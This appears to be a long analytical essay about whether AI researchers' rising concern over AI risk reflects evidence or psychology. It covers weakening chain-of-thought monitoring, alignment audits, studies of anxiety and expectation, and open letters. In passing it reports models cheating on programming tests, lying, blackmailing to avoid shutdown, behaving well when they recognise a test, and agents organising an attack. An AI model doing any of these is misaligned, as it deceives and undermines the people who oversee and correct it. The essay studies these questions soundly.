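Reasoning models gave researchers a new way to notice trouble, because a person or another AI can read the steps such a model writes out and look for signs that it intends to cheat or deceive. OpenAI rewarded its models for their results and tried not to reward or punish their reasoning, so that training would not directly encourage them to hide anything there. Pachocki writes that the company hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first such model, from users chiefly to protect this arrangement. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) saw promise in the method but warned that it might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

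Fourteen months after that warning, Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely on the method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, many of which the company has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a later study that he helped to supervise, traced these last two changes to training. Models that have learned to predict text better can solve more without written reasoning, and training by reward can increase their control over what they write. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but together they suggest that this kind of monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent.

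AISI's findings pointed the same way. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al.) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how people's ability to oversee AI would change, and the institute warned that this ability would probably erode unless someone intervened. The institute then tracked it in its pre-release tests of frontier models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

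Weaker monitoring makes a model's good behaviour less reassuring, though it is not itself evidence of bad intentions. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that a harmless model would never set off an alarm. If her monitoring would catch a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and it finds nothing, her estimate should fall to about 0.5 percent. If it would catch one only 30 percent of the time, her estimate should fall only to about 3.6 percent, nearly seven times as high. So if monitoring has weakened since last year, she can be more worried about this year's model than about last year's, even if both passed every test.

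This may explain how Pachocki can be so concerned while also writing that GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, was "significantly better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. He thinks that, without a good theory of generalisation, the ability to check alignment methods is arguably more important at present than the methods themselves.

### Why Pachocki would keep building

The essay's best-known claim is that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This still allows for full speed today and sets no date for slowing down. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards. He wants those standards to be mandatory and enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. He says that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

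He also thinks there is a good argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, because people will need them for defence. Models are becoming better than any human at breaking into computer systems, so agents will be able to reach all but the most secure infrastructure and do damage without a body. Some people will deliberately train agents to do harm, and those agents may go further than their operators intended. AI may also help someone engineer a pathogen. Defenders therefore have a short time to secure critical systems with the best available models, and will later need powerful, aligned AI to stop hostile agents as they act.

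The argument's weak point is its assumption that the defensive model will be aligned. If nobody can tell whether a very capable model is trustworthy, using it to guard critical systems could create the danger it is meant to prevent. Each lab's defensive model also gives its rivals a reason to build a stronger one. Pachocki sees at least part of this problem, and writes that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness. The argument is more convincing for modest uses, such as having today's models find and repair flaws in software, than for training much smarter models.

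He adds that safety and ability have tended to advance together. Training on human ratings is one example, and another is monitoring chains of thought, which became possible only once models could reason in writing. This is a fair point about the past, but the monitoring results suggest that progress can also take away a safety tool, since models that need less written reasoning give monitors less to read.

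His conduct is harder to reconcile with his worry. He says he does not mean that researchers as a group should greatly accelerate deep learning now, yet he directs OpenAI's research towards self-improving AI because he believes there is no other way to remain at the frontier. He also has a stake in the debate. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, calls AI companies flawed messengers on this subject because critics can reasonably accuse them of marketing, shifting blame and seeking rules that suit them. The argument for defence favours what OpenAI already wants to do. He also admits that the company's main monitoring method is weakening. This admission less obviously serves OpenAI's interests, and both the later OpenAI study and AISI's tests support what he says.

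### Researchers who became more optimistic

Watching working systems has also calmed people down. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, describes how his worry rose and then fell. Early in 2025, the first models to get large amounts of training by reward were behaving badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most such models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike grew nervous enough to write an internal memo, which he now says "didn't age well".

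Leike changed his mind mainly because of results from automated audits, and by January 2026 he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. In these audits, one AI puts the model under test into tempting situations, such as a coming shutdown that it can avoid only by harming people, and another AI judges what the model does. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was a lot more aligned by this measure than Anthropic's models from that May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. Models from OpenAI and Google improved at about the same time. Fairly simple additions to the training data had also reduced one kind of misbehaviour by Anthropic's agents to almost nothing.

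A model might score well in an audit only because it recognises that it is being tested. Leike takes this possibility seriously but gives some evidence that it was not the main reason for the improvement. Anthropic removed a set of training data that it found was making Opus 4.5 more aware of tests, and the model ended up both less aware of being tested and better behaved. If test awareness had been producing the good scores, reducing it should have lowered them. Leike makes this claim only about Anthropic's models.

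Leike does not think the problem is solved. He says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce, and that many present methods will not work in the same way once they can't. He hopes they only need to build an AI that is about as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to take over the job. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* places Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt among those who think effort can make a large difference. He puts the existential risk from misaligned AI at 7 percent if governments coordinate and safety research gets serious investment.

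Other researchers reported good behaviour in the same period. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, Evan Hubinger called most current language models "pretty well aligned", though he thought the hard part was still to come. Safeguards against misuse also improved. The UK government announced that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase, though they could still get around the rules of every system they tested.

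In March 2026, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, gave a more mixed verdict in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*. He wrote that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the growing stakes. He thought the best news was that models showed no very significant scheming or collusion, so developers could use one model to monitor another. Less than four months later, OpenAI's agents were organising an attack on a shared message board. The incident makes the absence of collusion look less secure than it did in March, though it doesn't show that models will cover up for one another, because the agents were cooperating with each other and not with a monitor.

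Leike, Hubinger and Barak all work on safety, so they cannot represent capability researchers. Leike's case is still useful because it contradicts the idea that worry only grows as the goal gets closer. AI advanced a great deal during 2025, but he became less worried as several models in a row behaved better, which is what one would expect if researchers respond to how systems behave. Paul Christiano became more worried. He had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe, but by September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, as reported in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

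### More danger or more bad news

An audit score and a list of incidents can both be accurate and still give opposite impressions. The audit measures how often a model misbehaves in a fixed set of situations, while the list grows as more agents are used. If agents do ten times as much work and misbehave half as often, there will be five times as many incidents. The list also grows when people look harder. In September, OpenAI announced that it had discovered six more instances of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). The announcement followed weeks of scrutiny, and a less thorough search would have found fewer instances.

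Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge of public interest after Coxon resigned, which grew when several chief executives called for a slowdown. The surge came two months after the incident at Hugging Face. No improved audit score has ever had a comparable effect on the news. Researchers follow the news too, and some may have become more worried simply because they heard about the same few incidents many times.

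However, incident counts are not always misleading. If each failure can now do more harm, risk may grow even as the rate of misbehaviour falls, which was Barak's point about the stakes. The monitoring results are also hard to dismiss as selective reporting, because AISI published its warning in May, then measured the relevant properties in the models it tested afterwards and found that some of those properties had weakened faster than expected. By Bayes' rule, people who already expected the decline should have revised their estimates only a little, mainly because of its speed. Those who had counted on being able to read models' reasoning for years to come had more reason to change their minds.

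The OpenAI researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* gives the most pessimistic answer to how much good behaviour should now count for. He argues that models can increasingly detect when they are being observed and will seem aligned whether or not they are. The field may already have reached the highest level of capability at which researchers can trust good test results. On this view, the likelihood ratio of a passed test in the formula is approaching one, because misaligned models are becoming almost as likely to pass as aligned ones.

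He may be right about the direction, but the argument has a limit. If bad behaviour is a reason to worry more, then an honest search that finds none must be a reason to worry less, if only slightly. Someone who raises their estimate of the risk after every incident but never lowers it after a quiet month will end up certain of disaster whatever the models do. And if dangerous models were so good at hiding, conspicuous incidents like the one in July should be rare. More likely, today's models hide their faults imperfectly, so researchers can still learn something from tests, though less than they could when Leike wrote in January.

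The evidence of 2026 seems to justify more worry than a well-informed researcher would have felt at the start of the year. The loss of monitoring is a better reason for that worry than the number of incidents. It is less clear whether researchers should worry more now than in early 2025. Models lied and cheated more readily then, but they could do less damage, and people could learn more from reading their reasoning.

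## How an approaching event changes feeling, and what holds worry back

Researchers may feel more worried because AGI seems near, even if their estimates of the risk stay the same. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how nearness affects fear, starting with rats.

### Wanting and fearing the same place

Neal Miller, a psychologist at Yale, wanted to explain why an animal that both wants and fears something often goes part of the way towards it and then stops. In his theory, the urge to approach a goal and the urge to avoid it both get stronger as the animal gets nearer, but the urge to avoid it grows faster. If *d* is the distance from the goal and each urge changes along a straight line, then

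*approach: A = a − bd*

*avoidance: V = v − wd, where w is greater than b*

Here *a* and *v* are the strengths of the two urges at the goal itself, and *b* and *w* are the rates at which they fade with distance. The animal advances while A is greater than V. It stops where the lines cross, at a distance of

*d = (v − a) / (w − b)*

With a = 10, b = 1, v = 14 and w = 2, an animal six steps from the goal has an urge to approach of 4 and an urge to avoid of 2, so it goes forward. Two steps away, the urges are 8 and 10, so it backs off. The lines cross at four steps, where both urges are 6 and the animal hesitates.

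Judson Brown measured the urges to approach and to avoid in 1948. He trained hungry rats to run down a two-metre alley to food, and gave other rats electric shocks at the end of the alley. Each rat wore a harness so that Brown could stop it and record how hard it pulled. The hungry rats pulled towards the food with about 57 grams at 30 centimetres from the end of the alley and about 41 grams at 170 centimetres. The shocked rats pulled away with about 200 grams at 30 centimetres but only about 2 grams at 170. Straight lines through each group's figures would cross about 140 centimetres from the end.

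Measurements at only two distances can't show whether the lines are straight. *Approach-Avoidance Conflict*, a study that timed 16 rats as they ran towards sugar water, found that the graph of their speed was partly curved. But Miller's argument depends only on the difference in steepness. He explained this difference by saying that a rat is hungry wherever it goes, while its fear depends on the sights and smells of the place where it got the shock. A capability researcher likewise takes her curiosity and ambition everywhere, but may feel afraid mainly when she sees a model do something alarming.

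In the example, a researcher who moves from six steps away to four feels three times as much fear (6 instead of 2), although she thinks no worse of the outcome (*v* is still 14). Her enthusiasm also grows, from 4 to 6. Miller's theory therefore predicts that people near a goal will be both more excited and more frightened.

Stronger incentives make the fear worse. If higher pay or a race with a rival raises *a* from 10 to 13, the researcher keeps going until she is one step from the goal, where both urges are 12. Her fear there is twice what it would have been at her earlier stopping point. If *a* rises above 14, she doesn't stop at all. So someone can be very frightened and keep building. Pachocki may be such a person, but he also gives arguments for continuing, and those explain his conduct without the findings from rats.

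The comparison fails when a researcher resigns. A rat that turns back gets further from the shock, but resigning doesn't move AGI further away in time, because other people go on building it. Leaving the lab may remove the daily reminders without making AGI seem any more distant.

### Why a near risk feels different

*Forsaking Optimism*, a 2006 review by Carroll, Sweeny and Shepperd, describes construal-level theory, which Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope applied to time in 1998. According to the theory, people think of distant events in general terms and of near ones in detail. They judge a distant goal mostly by how desirable it is and a near one mostly by whether they can achieve it. For example, someone who agrees in January to give a lecture in June thinks at first about the honour, but by May she is thinking about preparing her slides.

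A researcher in 2010 could similarly think of AGI as the machine that would cure diseases, while one in 2026 has to think about who will check what a thousand agents did overnight. This could make her more worried, because controlling AI looks harder in detail than in outline. But it could also reassure her, because an AI takeover would face practical obstacles too. Construal-level theory predicts that her thinking will become more concrete, but not whether this will make her more or less worried.

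In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), George Loewenstein and three colleagues argued that people both judge a risk and feel it, and that the two reactions can differ. Feelings respond strongly to how vivid and how near an event is, and only weakly to its probability. In one study they described, students agreed to tell a joke to their class the following week for a small payment, and most backed out when the time came. In others, people waited for a possible electric shock, and their reactions depended on how painful they expected it to be and very little on how likely it was.

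This would explain why Lena, the hypothetical researcher, slept worse even though she had halved her estimate of the risk. The drop from 10 to 5 percent would hardly affect her feelings, but they would change a great deal once she expected the danger in the next few years instead of in her grandchildren's time.

The best evidence about how worried people feel over a longer period comes from law graduates awaiting their California bar exam results. They must pass to practise, and they wait four months for a result they can do nothing to change. Kate Sweeny and Sara Andrews followed 50 of them in 2011, questioning them before the exam, four times during the wait and soon after the result. Their anxiety rose as the result approached, according to Medical Xpress' *Waiting for uncertain news is easier for some people than for others* (2014). Stress was also high in the first days after the exam,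 according to FindLaw, so it fell before it rose again.

If researchers' worry followed the same path, it would jump after a shock such as the release of ChatGPT, ease as they got used to the news, and return when they thought AGI was almost there. Two surveys a few years apart could then show that worry had risen, fallen or stayed the same, depending on when they took place.

### Expectations before exam and test results

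An approaching event can also change what people predict. In a 1996 series of studies by James Shepperd and two colleagues, students predicted their score on a course exam four times. Several weeks before the exam, they overestimated their scores. After taking it, they were about right. Moments before the professor handed back their papers, they underestimated their scores.

Part of this fall occurs because students who have taken an exam know how hard it was. Carroll and colleagues give a clearer example of new information lowering expectations, using students' predictions of their first salary. Final-year students made lower and more accurate predictions as graduation approached, probably because they had started looking for jobs. Younger students, who had learned nothing new, didn't change theirs.

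But the exam students' final drop came when they had no new information. Shepperd thought they were preparing themselves for a bad result, which is "far less unpleasant if it is expected", he says in the University of Florida's *Impending Graduation Leads Seniors To Brace For The Worst* (1996). Psychologists call this bracing. Optimism doesn't seem to prevent it. In nine studies by Sweeny and Angelica Falkenstein, some of them with bar-exam takers, optimists braced as much as pessimists, according to the British Psychological Society.

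The study most like the AI case is about the risk of illness. Taylor and Shepperd (1998) told students about an invented medical condition with severe consequences and said that 20 percent of students tested positive for it. Students who expected to take the test put their own chance of testing positive above 20 percent, and their estimates rose over time, while the estimates of students who did not expect a test stayed the same. When the experimenters described the condition as harmless, nobody became more pessimistic.

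Other experiments that Carroll and colleagues review suggest that stakes and control also matter. Students heard that a quarter of them would soon get an unexpected $78 bill because of an office error. Those who were short of money gave higher estimates of their chance of getting the bill than the others did. When the error meant a refund, the two groups gave similar estimates. In another experiment, students who thought they had a 50 percent chance of serious illness were less inclined to expect it if medicine could control it. An AI researcher who believes her team can fix whatever goes wrong might therefore give a lower estimate of the risk than an outsider with the same facts.

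To test whether anxiety itself causes the pessimism, Shepperd, Grace and colleagues gave students another explanation for their anxiety (*Anxiety and Outcome Predictions*, 2005). The students drank a cup of decaffeinated coffee and took a 40-question reasoning test. The experimenter then told some of them that the coffee was strong and might make them jittery, and told the others that it was decaffeinated. Some students expected their results within minutes, and the rest expected them in three days. The table gives the average number of points by which each group overestimated its score.

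| | Results in three days | Results within minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Told the coffee was decaffeinated | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Told the coffee was strong | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Students about to get their results lost their optimism unless they could blame their nervousness on coffee. Shepperd and colleagues conclude that people treat their own anxiety as a sign that they have done badly. If AI researchers do the same, their anxiety can raise their estimates of risk.

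However, the students who knew the coffee was decaffeinated reported almost the same anxiety whether their results were minutes away (18.0 on a scale from 10 to 40) or three days away (18.3). If growing anxiety caused the pessimism, those minutes away from their results should have been more anxious. The experiment was also small, with 101 usable answers across four groups.

A much larger study also found that expectations fall, but anxiety played a smaller part. *The Causes and Consequences of Drifting Expectations* reports on 625 chemistry students who predicted their grades by phone, once within half an hour of each exam and again just before they saw the grade two to four days later. On average they lowered their prediction by 2.7 points out of 100. They lowered it in 43 percent of cases, raised it in 12 percent and left it unchanged in 45 percent. Anxious students lowered theirs slightly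 more, but a disappointing grade on the previous exam had a far greater effect. If researchers are similar, a bad surprise such as the Hugging Face incident should make them more pessimistic about the next model than general nervousness does.

Expectations don't always fall as people wait for a result. Bennett (2022), in *No evidence for short-timescale temporal declines in expectations*, ran two experiments with 60 people each, who bet on cards and waited 12 seconds for the result. Some of the cards were face down, but people could work out the odds fairly well. Their stated chance of winning stayed level during the wait, and so did their willingness to take a smaller sure payment instead. A win was worth only about three cents. Bennett cites a review of earlier studies in which expectations generally fell further over days or weeks than over short waits.

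### What holds worry back

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with what they do. Leon Festinger, who proposed the idea in 1957, thought people reduce the discomfort by changing whatever is easiest to change. For a researcher who builds AI and thinks it may kill people, deciding that the danger is small is much easier than leaving her job.

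In the classic test, Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) gave students an hour of very dull work, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that it was fun. When the students later rated the work on a scale from −5 to 5, those paid $20 gave it about zero and those paid $1 gave it 1.35. According to Festinger and Carlsmith, $20 was reason enough to lie, but students who had lied for $1 persuaded themselves that the work had not been so bad.

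By this logic, people in AI who earn millions should find it easier to admit the danger, because the money already gives them a reason to do the work. People who took the work because they believed it was good for the world would feel the most pressure to play the danger down.

But the theory did less well in a replication that David Vaidis and colleagues ran in 39 laboratories and published in 2024. Students wrote an essay against their own opinion, some after being told they were free to refuse and others without being given a choice. Dissonance theory predicts that the first group will change their minds more, because they can't tell themselves that someone made them do it. The two groups changed by about the same amount. Arguing for a view did seem to make people more favourable to it, so a researcher who often tells visitors that AI will be safe may come to believe it, though perhaps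 not for the reason Festinger gave.

Motivated reasoning is a more general tendency to find arguments for what one would like to be true. The psychologist Ziva Kunda pointed out in 1990 that it has limits, because people want to feel they are being fair and need reasons that would satisfy someone else. An engineer can't easily convince herself that a collapsed bridge is standing. There is much more room for motivated reasoning about the long-run danger of AI, since respected researchers disagree and nobody can yet check who is right.

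*Causes and Consequences of Expectation Trajectories* reports evidence of this tendency from a survey that questioned California voters repeatedly in the month before a ballot on legalising cannabis. Well-informed voters became less confident that the measure would pass, as the polls warranted, but being well informed made less difference to voters who wanted it to pass than to those who opposed it. Supporters who stayed optimistic were also more likely to vote, and more disappointed when the measure failed. An AI lab may benefit from its optimists in the same way, because people who expect things to go well have more reason to keep working.

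A researcher who has spent ten years learning to train large models will lose part of the value of her skills, friendships and shares if she stops. This is a sensible reason to stay, but it isn't evidence about whether the job is dangerous, and motivated reasoning consists partly in treating it as if it were.

People may also put more into a choice because it has gone badly, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In an experiment by Barry Staw (1976), business students split a company's research money between two divisions. Students who had picked a division themselves, and then learned that it had done badly, gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. The other groups each gave less than $10 million on average. This applies less well to AI capability research, which has been succeeding and has no losses to win back. It might apply to safety plans. A lab leader who has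 promised that a certain method will keep models under control could respond to its failures by spending more on it.

### Bengio's account of changing his mind

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), Yoshua Bengio describes how both sets of forces affected him. He recalls that for most of a career that began in 1986, he gave little thought to misuse or loss of control because his results were so far from human abilities. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the control of AI and understood the argument "intellectually", but had not taken in what it meant for him emotionally. He expected human-level AI in "decades to centuries", and he felt good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

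When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Yoshua Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than critical. GPT-4 then improved at the deliberate reasoning he had thought was missing, apparently without any basic change in design. He had also spent more than two years on his own method that might supply such reasoning, so he had particular reason to think the remaining gap could close. By August 2023 he was 90 percent confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He read more about safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* describes his reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral" and says he needed the whole winter and much of the spring to adjust.

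Much of Bengio's worry is an ordinary response to a shorter timeline, as in Hinton's case. But his feelings don't seem to have changed only because his forecast did. He had known Russell's argument for years, and it troubled him only when the event seemed close. He writes that his grandchild, then 20 months old, was very present in his thoughts, and that some days he wished he could put the whole subject aside.

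Bengio also explains why a researcher might resist worrying. Most people want to think of themselves as good, and it hurts to learn that their life's work may do great harm, so it is tempting to take comfort in reassuring arguments. The BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he denies having said so. He actually said that the subject is emotionally hard for people who have built their career and identity on doing something useful. By Festinger's logic, these people should find it hardest to admit the danger.

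Bengio wrote all this after he had changed his mind, and people who look back on a conversion tend to remember it as simpler than it was. His incentives have changed too. By October 2026 he was urging safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs, and it would now embarrass him to decide that the danger had always been small. He accepts that he probably still has biases, and asks people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

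His account doesn't justify dismissing calm researchers as being in denial. Worried researchers can have psychological motives too, as Meindertsma and Ivanov discuss in *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*. LeCun may have a career to protect and still be right about language models, so his reasons for calm should be judged as arguments.

### From exams to AI

The longest wait in these studies lasted four months, whereas respondents to the 2023 ESPAI survey expected HLMI in 24 years. The research on exams doesn't show that an event 24 years away feels nearer than one 37 years away. The law graduates' anxiety was greatest at the beginning and end of their wait. If an approaching event does affect worry about AI, the effect should appear mainly among people who expect AGI within a year or two. More of them probably work at frontier labs than at universities, so the effect could be mistaken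 for one of working close to the systems.

Students also know when their results will come, and people tend to brace for bad news only when they expect an answer soon. AGI has no such date. Labs do have smaller events with known dates, such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities. Researchers might become gloomy before each test and recover afterwards, without growing more worried over the long run.

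Bracing seems to apply mostly to a person's own results. Early evidence from Carroll and colleagues suggests that people stay optimistic about a close friend's result even when it is imminent. A review by Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd found that people mainly change their estimates of their own risk when feedback is near. An AI catastrophe would happen to the researcher and to everyone else, so it is unclear whether she would brace for it as she would for a personal result. In the cannabis vote, which was also a shared outcome, the fall in expectations largely followed the polls.

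The usual motive for bracing, avoiding disappointment, also makes little sense for the worst outcomes, such as human extinction, which would leave nobody to be disappointed. Shepperd and colleagues asked students why they had lowered their predictions as an exam came back. Of the 96 who gave a usable reason, 37 percent said they wanted to avoid disappointment, 26 percent mentioned anxiety or insecurity, and 11 percent mentioned new information. A researcher might still brace for a lesser failure, such as her lab having to withdraw a model.

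It isn't obvious which result AI researchers hope for. If they see AGI as success, bracing should make them less confident of achieving it as the date approaches and move their forecasts later, but ESPAI forecasts moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. If they fear a catastrophe, bracing should raise their estimates of the risk, but the survey's median stayed at 5 percent and its mean fell. The surveys therefore provide no evidence that nearness has raised estimates of the risk across the field. Nearness may still have made researchers feel worse, which ESPAI did not measure.

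### Telling a feeling from a reason

A survey could separate the two by asking the same researchers every few months for their timeline, their conditional risk, their estimate of the risk by a fixed year and how worried they feel. A researcher might expect advanced AI in 2032 and put the risk by 2050 at 8 percent. If she gives the same answers in 2030 but is far more worried, nearness is a likely cause. If her estimate has risen to 10 percent because she now puts the chance of arrival by 2050 at 90 percent instead of 72, the arithmetic accounts for the increase. The survey needs a fixed year because her estimate of the risk over "the next five years" should rise between 2026 and 2030 even if nothing surprises her. By 2030, that period would include her expected arrival date.

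How long the worry lasts would also be informative. Carroll and colleagues think that drops in optimism are mostly temporary and fade when the anxiety does. If a lab's staff raised their estimates just before a major test, the model behaved as expected, and their estimates returned to the old level within a week, that would look like bracing. An increase caused by a newly discovered flaw should last until someone fixes it or shows it is harmless.

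The coffee experiment suggests a more direct test. Before asking researchers about risk, an interviewer could remind half of them, chosen at random, that long hours and poor sleep make people jumpy. The reminder adds no information about AI, so if that half gave lower risk estimates, some of the others' concern would have come from treating their own tiredness as evidence of risk. The interviewer could also show informed outsiders with no career in AI the same test results that the lab's staff saw. If the outsiders raised their estimates by as much as the staff did, the results would explain the staff's increase better than nerves would.

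Even worry that began as a feeling could improve a researcher's judgement. In the coffee experiment, the students who expected their results within minutes and had nothing else to blame their nerves on predicted their scores most accurately, while the other three groups overestimated theirs by two or three points. Bengio now thinks he was wrong to be calm before 2023. If he is right, the fear that came with a nearer date helped him take seriously an argument he had already understood.

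## Open letters, and how private worry becomes public

Bengio signed a public letter about AI in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out. Pachocki waited three years to tell the public about the night that convinced him. When worried researchers speak up depends partly on what others are saying, so public worry can jump within days even if private worry has hardly changed.

### One threshold in a hundred

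In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied decisions such as joining a riot or a strike, which become less risky as more people join. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In his example, 100 people in a square have thresholds from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

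If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a demented troublemaker watched by solid citizens in the second.

*F(n)* is the number of people with a threshold of *n* or less. If *n* people are rioting now, *F(n)* people will be rioting at the next step, so the riot stops growing when *F(n) = n*. In the first crowd *F(1)* is 2, so the riot grows. In the second *F(1)* is 1, so the riot stops at one person.

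Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured teachers, because they have more to lose. For the same reason, a famous professor might sign a warning about AI alone, while a new employee on a work visa might wait until 80 colleagues had signed. A slight fall in a few thresholds could then raise the number of signatures from one to a hundred, so the length of a list is weak evidence of how far anyone's opinion has moved.

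Real groups are probably less sensitive to gaps in thresholds than the crowd in the square. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour reduces this sensitivity. Someone with a threshold of 2 may occasionally act early, for instance, and set the others off. The organisers of open letters also collect names privately before they publish, so nobody has to go first in public. Without measurements of researchers' thresholds, the model shows only that a jump could happen without anyone changing their mind.

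### Opinions people hide

The economist Timur Kuran studied what people conclude from others' silence, whereas Granovetter's rioters respond to what others do. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) he described "preference falsification", in which people express the view they think is acceptable instead of the one they hold. Everyone who does this makes the acceptable view look more popular, which gives others a reason to hide their own opinions. Kuran used the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everybody, including many opponents of the governments that fell, few of whom had known how many people agreed with them.

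The ESPAI surveys fit this account quite well, since the median estimate of the risk was the same in 2016, when few AI researchers discussed extinction in public, as it was after the warnings of 2023. The doctoral student who told Field and colleagues that people might mock him as a crackpot was describing the kind of pressure Kuran had in mind. But some researchers may have stayed silent without hiding anything, because a 5 percent chance of disaster several decades away seemed too remote to mention.

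The pressure can also push people to express more worry than they feel. After a revolution, people who were content with the old government may claim they always opposed it. Similarly, if a lab's chief executive and chief scientist both sign a warning, an employee who thinks the danger is exaggerated may sign too, or at least stop voicing that doubt. The number of signatures can therefore overstate private worry as well as understate it.

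### 2015: more research

The first big open letter followed a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks to humanity's survival. The institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommended "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". It did not mention extinction, and it gave more space to possible benefits, such as an end to disease and poverty, than to pitfalls.

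According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), just over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by 11 January, among them all three founders of DeepMind. The total later reached 11,251. The list has no breakdown by type of work, but many of the leading signatories were capability researchers, including Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, then at Google.

LeCun and Etzioni also signed, although both have been among the field's best-known sceptics about AI catastrophe. Dietterich, who later criticised ESPAI, signed too. Anyone who wanted AI to work properly could agree with this letter, so signing it is hardly evidence of worry.

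The letter's signatories got at least part of what they asked for. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported that Elon Musk pledged $10 million on 15 January for the kind of research the letter described.

### March 2023: a six-month pause

The next letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Pausing would cost the labs money. The letter said that the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

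More than 1,100 people signed in the first week. Fortune (2023) named Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, among the signers. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures, but the signers are so varied that the share who are capability researchers is unknown.

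For a course paper, *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students asked some of the letter's first signers why they had signed (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023). They wrote to 143 signers, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer had not read the whole text.

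The signatories who replied had signed because they thought AI was moving too fast and wanted developers, regulators or the public to notice. Many were worried about misinformation, lost jobs or the concentration of power. One, the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious, which amounts to lowering their thresholds. The sample is small, and people who answer such emails may be unusual. Still, the replies show that treating every signature as an endorsement of the text could seriously mislead a reader.

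No pause followed. The labs went on to train systems much more powerful than GPT-4.

### May 2023: one sentence

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a statement on AI risk. The center wrote that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no specific measures. According to the news site techyes, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told The New York Times that a long list of remedies would have diluted the message.

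This time the heads of the three leading labs signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Hinton and Bengio, along with Sutskever, who had worked on every version of GPT, and David Silver, one of the scientists behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo. No leader from Meta had signed. The several hundred signers included philosophers, climate scientists and pandemic experts, so the share of capability researchers is again unclear, but they were prominent at the top of the list.

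In terms close to Kuran's, the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share them. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A researcher can learn from a survey that many colleagues are privately concerned, but she can also learn from a public list of signatories that those colleagues know about one another, which makes it safer to speak.

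In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety and set up the institute now known as AISI. The statement may have contributed to both decisions, but so may ChatGPT, which ministers had also seen.

### October 2025: a prohibition

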